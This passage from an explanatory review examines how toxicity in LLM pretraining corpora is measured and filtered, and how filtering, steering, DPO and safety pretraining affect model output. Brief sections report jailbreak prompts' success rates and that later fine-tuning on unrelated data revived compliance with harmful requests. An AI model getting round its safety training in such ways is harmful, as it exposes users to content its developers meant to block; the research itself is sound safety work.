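The most uncertain figure is the count of toxic pages among those the classifier passed. The sample contained 7, but by chance it could easily have contained 3 or 14. Auditors can reduce this uncertainty by sampling more pages that score just below the cut-off or that a second instrument flags, as long as they record the chances of selection and weight the results accordingly.

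Several people should rate each page because one rater's opinion is a noisy estimate of the majority opinion. In Threadsafe's simulations, using one rater per comment made the intervals 1.53 times as wide as using all the available raters. Using three raters, and adding two more whenever the first three disagreed, made the intervals only 1.07 times as wide and required an average of 3.6 raters per comment.

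The labelled sample can also reveal errors like the one with "you". Among pages that people judged harmless, auditors can compare how often the classifier flags news and forums, or pages that do and don't address the reader. If the rates differ, comparing the classifier's raw percentages across corpora with different mixes of these pages will be misleading. Auditors who use an online service should also rescore a fixed set of texts each time, as Pozzobon and colleagues suggest, so that they notice when the model has changed.

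Reading 5,000 pages would take 300 hours at 3.6 readers per page and one minute per reading. Each corpus needs its own sample because the error rates differ between kinds of text. Auditing all ten corpora from the 2023 comparison would therefore take about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of one person's working time. In practice it would take longer, because a scientific paper takes more than a minute to read.

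## Corpus toxicity and the safety of trained models

Even a well-audited percentage describes a body of text, while most people who ask for it want to know how a model trained on that text will behave. Getting from one to the other takes an argument with four premises:

1. The published percentage rises and falls with the amount of toxic text in a corpus.
2. Toxic text in the training data makes a model produce more toxic text.
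3. Removing the documents that an instrument flags makes the model safer.
4. Later safety training doesn't erase the difference.

Developers often filter the corpus first and train the model for safety afterwards. In a recent example, described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers filtered "not safe for work" text out of the corpus, trained a second copy of the model for safety, and merged what it had learned into the final model. Researchers can't tell from a finished model like Beam how much the filtering contributed, so the useful evidence comes from experiments that train several models on different versions of one corpus.

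### Whether the percentage tracks toxic text

The two figures for C4, 5.75% and 0.01%, suggest that the reported percentage is only weakly linked to the amount of toxic text. Filtering experiments also give reason to doubt the link. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* reports that Perspective gave 0.6% of C4's documents a score of 0.5 or more. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* found that deleting the C4 documents that scored above 0.5 on Perspective removed 24.2% of the data.

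Part of this fortyfold difference probably comes from the unit, since the 24.2% is probably a share of tokens, not documents. Shutterstock's word list removed 21.4% of the same data, which matches the share of C4's tokens that Dodge and colleagues found it removed. The team also used a version of C4 that still contained the pages the word list deletes, and the two studies may have split long documents differently. Whatever the explanation, a developer who read the 0.6% as the amount of text a Perspective filter would remove could be badly wrong.

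### Training on more toxic text

The most direct test of the second premise is to add toxic text to the training data and measure the effect. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, using Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained every version of the model on the same amount of C4 and added different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its lack of restrictions. The 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of the data, in steps of 5 percentage points. They trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance.

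The models then continued 3,000 prompts each from RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, which contains harmless and toxic statements about 13 demographic groups. Perspective rated the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. With 10% 4chan text, the score rose from 41.4 to 49.5 on ToxiGen and from 31.2 to 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts. On ToxiGen, it generally kept rising until 4chan made up 20% of the data.

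This supports the premise for large changes in the data. It is much weaker evidence about the differences between ordinary web corpora, which Mendu and colleagues put at a couple of percentage points. Li and colleagues also treat C4 as almost entirely clean and 4chan as almost entirely toxic, so their 10% is the share of text taken from 4chan, not a toxicity rate measured with a classifier or taxonomy.

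*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports an experiment with a more realistic share of toxic text, using a small corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing all of these sentences significantly reduced the model's measured social bias and slightly harmed its performance. Removing an equal number of non-toxic sentences instead harmed performance about as much but reduced bias less, so the larger reduction came from removing toxic sentences and not just from shrinking the corpus.

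They also had a larger language model rewrite the toxic sentences while preserving their meaning. Performance improved slightly, but bias fell surprisingly little. The researchers suggest that the larger model may have introduced its own biases into the corpus. Another possibility is that models still learn a hostile claim when it is worded politely. However, these tests all measured bias, which overlaps with toxic output but is not the same.

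### HAVOC and the missing comparison

Mendu and colleagues also measured harmful output, with a test called HAVOC. They took passages from the web pages they had labelled and used a language model to choose where to cut each one, so that the first part was as likely as possible to lead to a toxic continuation. This gave 10,376 prompts. Six base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, each continued the prompts for up to 200 tokens. The models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families and had 1 to 27 billion parameters.

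On average across the six models, 26.7% of completions counted as harmful. The rate was 76% when the prompt was itself toxic and 12.3% when it was safe or topical. If the 12.3% covers all the non-toxic prompts, about 23% of the prompts must have been toxic. Had only 5% been toxic, the overall rate would have been about 15.5%. The 26.7% therefore depends heavily on the mix of prompts and is not a rate to expect in ordinary use.

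The 76% figure requires even more caution because the LLM labeler judged the prompt and completion together, so a harmless completion could count as harmful if the prompt was toxic. In one published example, the prompt describes tricking a man with a fake pregnancy test. The model's cautious reply lowered the combined label to topical, but a blander reply might not have.

Some labels also look wrong. One prompt claims that microwaved food causes cancer, and the model continued it with a confused remark about European women being reserved. The labeler marked the result as toxic. The same labeling prompt had helped select the passages, so any quirk in its definition of harm affected both which passages were used and how the results were labeled.

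HAVOC cannot link corpus figures to model behaviour, because the team did not train any models or compare a model with a version trained on cleaner data. The six models had fairly similar rates, which the team takes as a sign that training on non-toxic data could help. But the rates would also be similar if the difficulty of the prompts mattered more than the training data. Mendu and colleagues list training on filtered data as future work.

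### Training on less toxic text

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* compares models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on versions of C4 and The Pile filtered at five Perspective toxicity cut-offs. It also tests Shutterstock's word list and, on C4, an inverse filter that removes the documents with the lowest toxicity scores.

They measured how much toxic text a model generates and how well it recognises toxic text after further training on labelled examples. The table gives the results for C4 as average percentage changes from the model trained on unfiltered data.

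| Filter | Data kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic documents removed | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Perspective above 0.95 removed | 97.7% | 0.0% | −0.7% |
| Perspective above 0.9 removed | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Perspective above 0.7 removed | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Perspective above 0.5 removed | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
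| Perspective above 0.3 removed | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Word list | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% |

Stricter toxicity filtering steadily reduced toxic generation. Removing the cleanest 8% of the data increased it, so having less data doesn't explain the reduction. Training on the 73% of C4 that a quality filter kept also increased toxic generation, by 11%.

Filtering also made the model worse at recognising toxicity. With the strictest filter, accuracy on one of the hardest test sets fell from 84.2% to 75.6%. The team therefore recommends the inverse filter for models that will be used to build moderation tools.

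The size of the benefit also depended on the corpus. The 0.3 cut-off kept about 60% of the data in both The Pile and C4, but it reduced toxic generation by 31% for The Pile and 52% for C4. Developers therefore can't predict the improvement from the percentage of text removed.

### Word lists and classifiers as filters

In a rough comparison from the same experiments, the classifier reduced toxic generation about as much as the word list while removing only about two-thirds as much text. On C4, the classifier removed 14.2% of the data at a 0.7 cut-off, and the word list removed 21.4%. On The Pile, the classifier removed 19.3% of the data at a 0.5 cut-off and reduced toxic generation by 26.7%, while the word list removed 29.3% and reduced it by 28.0%.

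In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) compared the methods more directly. They trained four models with between 160 million and about a billion parameters on a billion tokens of OpenWebText. The word filter removed training examples containing a term on Shutterstock's list, while the classifier filter removed examples that Detoxify scored above 0.25. They replaced the removed examples with clean text, so every model was trained on the same amount of data.

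Each model generated 25 short continuations for each of up to 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The table shows the percentage of prompts with at least one continuation classified as toxic, first by Detoxify and then by ToxiGen-RoBERTa, a classifier for implicit toxicity such as stereotypes.

| Model | Grader | No filter | Word filter | Detoxify filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Detoxify | 56.0% | 39.0% | 30.4% |
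| | ToxiGen-RoBERTa | 55.0% | 43.4% | 38.4% |
| Pythia-410M | Detoxify | 57.5% | 42.4% | 33.4% |
| | ToxiGen-RoBERTa | 56.2% | 45.2% | 39.7% |
| Pythia-1B | Detoxify | 59.1% | 44.8% | 35.7% |
| | ToxiGen-RoBERTa | 56.3% | 45.5% | 41.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Detoxify | 59.3% | 42.2% | 35.0% |
| | ToxiGen-RoBERTa | 56.4% | 44.5% | 40.9% |

Both filters helped every model under both graders, which is good evidence that removing flagged text reduces toxic output. The classifier filter beat the word filter by 7 to 9 percentage points under Detoxify, but its lead was only 4 to 6 points under ToxiGen-RoBERTa.

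Some of the classifier's remaining lead may come from its low cut-off of 0.25, which makes it a stricter filter. Without knowing how many examples each filter removed, we can't tell whether the classifier selected better examples to remove or just removed more.

Much of the toxic output remained after filtering. Coalson and colleagues write that changing the data generally works less well than other ways of reducing toxicity, citing Gehman and colleagues, who had trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 OpenWebText documents. Coalson and colleagues also tried to find the responsible documents with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a given output. This worked even less well than the filters. Retraining the smallest model without the 10% of examples that most influenced toxic output reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of the examples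 reduced it by 33% but made the model's perplexity 21% worse.

Influential documents often contained mostly common, harmless tokens, so IF-Guide picks out about 2% of individual tokens and penalises the model during training for predicting them. On Pythia-1B, this lowered the Detoxify figure from 59.1% to 6.5% but raised perplexity from 18.7 to 22.2.

### When one tool filters and grades

Coalson and colleagues deliberately used Detoxify both to filter the corpus and to evaluate the models, because they wanted to show the classifier filter at its best. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* likewise uses Perspective for both. The risk is that models trained on the filtered corpus learn to avoid whatever the classifier scores as toxic, so part of the improvement measured with that classifier is an artifact of using it for both steps.

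Suppose a classifier detects open abuse, misses politely worded hatred, and wrongly flags harmless text about minorities. A developer removes everything it flags from the corpus, trains a new model, and compares 1,000 of its outputs with 1,000 from the old model.

| Outputs per 1,000 | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Openly abusive | 100 | 40 |
| Politely hateful | 100 | 100 |
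| Harmless but flagged | 50 | 10 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 150 | 50 |
| Toxic in fact | 200 | 140 |

Toxic output has fallen by 30%, but the fall measured by the classifier is 67%. By the classifier's measure, the loss of 40 harmless outputs about minorities also counts as an improvement in safety.

The results for IF-Guide show how much the choice of classifier can matter. IF-Guide made toxic output from Pythia-1B nine times rarer as measured by Detoxify, which was also used to choose the method's examples of toxicity. As measured by ToxiGen-RoBERTa, which targets implicit toxicity, the rate of toxic output fell from 56.3% to 23.0%, a factor of 2.4. Part of the difference may arise because implicit toxicity is harder to remove. A second classifier for explicit toxicity would have separated that explanation from the effect of using Detoxify both to choose the examples and to grade the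 results.

*Detoxification for LLM* adds a different check, counting the roots of toxic words in a model's output. The model produced fewer of them per thousand tokens after training on cleaned text. Counting per token was sensible because the cleaned model's replies to toxic prompts had become somewhat shorter. Some were empty, and an empty reply passes any toxicity test without being useful.

An independent test would compare at least four models that differ only in their training data: one trained on the full corpus, one without the text that a word list flags, one without the text that a classifier flags, and one with the same amount of text removed at random. Training each several times with different random seeds would show how much results vary by chance. People who don't know which model wrote which output would judge all the outputs, including empty and unhelpful replies, using a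 written definition of toxicity. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between toxicity rates of 10% and 8%, researchers would need about 3,200 outputs from each model. If they also use Perspective, they should score all the outputs at about the same time, since its scores have changed over the years.

### What remains after safety training

All the results so far concern base models, which few people use directly. Li and colleagues also tested how easily they could make their models less toxic after pretraining, and found it easier with the models whose pretraining data included 4chan.

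The methods tested included an instruction to be respectful, steering, and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Steering changes a model's internal activity while it writes. A concept such as toxicity can correspond to a direction in that activity, and steering pushes the activity in the opposite direction. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. The last column of the table below gives the loss, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary text.

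| Method | 4chan share | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| | 10% | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 0% | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| | 10% | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 0% | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| | 10% | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 0% | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| | 10% | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 0% | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
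| | 10% | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 0% | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| | 10% | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The model trained on more toxic data was more toxic before treatment but less toxic after every kind of treatment. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, the difference was much smaller (37.6 against 39.3 on ToxiGen).

Part of the 4chan model's advantage under steering disappears when it is compared with a clean model that predicts text equally well. The clean model with strong steering and the 4chan model with medium steering have nearly the same loss (2.88 and 2.85). At these settings, the 4chan model is much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The DPO result is more convincing, because toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts fell by more than half with hardly any extra loss.

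Li and colleagues explain the pattern with the idea of entanglement. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts must overlap. If *v*ᵢ is the direction for concept *i*, with length 1, they define its entanglement as

max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*.

A concept's entanglement is 0 if its direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and adding examples of it reduced the overlap. If toxicity is rare in the data, its direction may overlap with those of unrelated concepts, in which case steering the model away from toxicity also damages those concepts.

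The evidence that this happens in Olmo-1B is weaker. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity recognised toxic text more accurately when 4chan made up 25% of the training data, but only by about one percentage point on average. The team also tested the models with 200 prompts designed to force harmful answers. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one, a gap that could be due to chance.

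A higher percentage of toxic training text evidently doesn't have to make the finished model more toxic, but these experiments don't mean that developers should add 4chan to their corpora. The best share of 4chan data was about 10% for this model, and the team warns that others would have to find their own best share. All the toxicity scores came from Perspective, so the improvement might not extend to hostility that Perspective misses.

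*Safety Pretraining* supports a similar conclusion, although it favours intervening before safety training. The researchers scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures. After the same instruction and safety training, every model refused nearly all harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which are unrelated to safety, and tested them on the harmful requests again.

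| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten versions of text scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on text scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education texts | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe. The team attributes this to the model not learning how to respond to harmful material it has never seen. The five-point difference could partly reflect variation between training runs, and the filter was deliberately over-inclusive, so it also removed many harmless pages. Still, the result does not support the idea that filtering alone makes a model safer. The improvements came from the material that replaced the flagged text.

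Finally, the team placed a special marker in unsafe passages during pretraining, then steered the model away from continuations likely to produce it. With this method, the success rate was about 8%. Adding the marker only during fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a related finding about filtering out discussion of AI. The researchers suspected that a model might learn to behave badly from reading about AI that behaves badly. Post-training, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, largely removed the gap between filtered and unfiltered models, and the researchers judged that the small gains didn't justify the complexity of filtering at scale.

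Together, these studies suggest that safety training hides most effects of differences in pretraining data, but that later fine-tuning can bring some of them back. Coalson and colleagues found a possible reason in one of their models. DPO barely changed the model's tendency towards toxic words until the last three layers, where it lowered their average probability only from 0.16 to 0.13. The pretraining data may therefore matter most for models that other people can download and fine-tune.

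### What filtering costs

Filtering out toxic text can also make a model less capable. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, removing C4 documents with toxicity scores above 0.5 lowered question-answering performance by 2.0% on average, and lowering the cut-off to 0.3 reduced it by 2.7%. Removing the least toxic documents instead raised it by 1.7%.

Having less data may explain some of the loss, but a quality filter that removed slightly more of C4 improved performance by 1.2%. The content of the flagged documents probably matters too. They were 2.5 times as long as the average C4 document. Books were the most toxic part of The Pile and among the best written, so a filter that removes novels with swearing and sex scenes also removes a lot of good prose.

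Averages can hide larger losses for particular groups. When Xu and colleagues steered GPT-2 away from toxic text, it became far worse at predicting harmless African-American English. They applied their methods to an already trained model, but filtering a corpus could have a similar effect, because C4's blocklist removed a much larger share of documents in that dialect than of other documents.

Filtering may also reduce model performance more as developers use more computing power. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared unfiltered Common Crawl text with five filtered versions, including one that kept only 2.1% of the data. Small models did better when trained on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered text if they trained for long enough. Large models even benefited from extra documents with all their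 words shuffled.

Mohri and colleagues ran these tests on samples of up to 10 billion tokens. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, they project that unfiltered text would become better for training than one standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs today, so they expect filtering to remain useful while computing power is limited.

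Mohri and colleagues measure how well models predict text and answer standard test questions, not whether they produce toxic output. Their study is therefore relevant to whether a toxicity filter harms a model's performance, but it doesn't establish whether the filter makes the model safer. Most of the experiments on toxic text used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can keep bad data separate from good data internally, while a small one can't. If so, toxic training text could affect a large model's ordinary output less than these experiments suggest.

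### Filtering out a field of knowledge

Filtering has a clearer purpose when the target is specific information. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) is about filtering out a narrow field of dangerous knowledge. If a model never reads the facts it needs for a dangerous task, it can't simply recall them, and researchers can test this with questions that have right and wrong answers instead of using the filter to score the model's output.

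Toxicity is hard to measure because someone who understands insults can use the same vocabulary kindly or cruelly, and there is no answer key for whether a reply is hostile. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes how filtering medical text affects safety training. The researchers removed medical tokens from the training data, then taught the models to refuse medical questions. These models learned to refuse at least as well as a model trained on unfiltered data, but models trained with whole medical documents removed did poorly.

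The researchers reason that a model without medical knowledge only has to separate unfamiliar words from familiar ones. Removing toxic documents doesn't make the words in them unfamiliar, because the same words appear throughout the rest of the corpus. The model still has to learn which uses are toxic, but has fewer examples to learn from.
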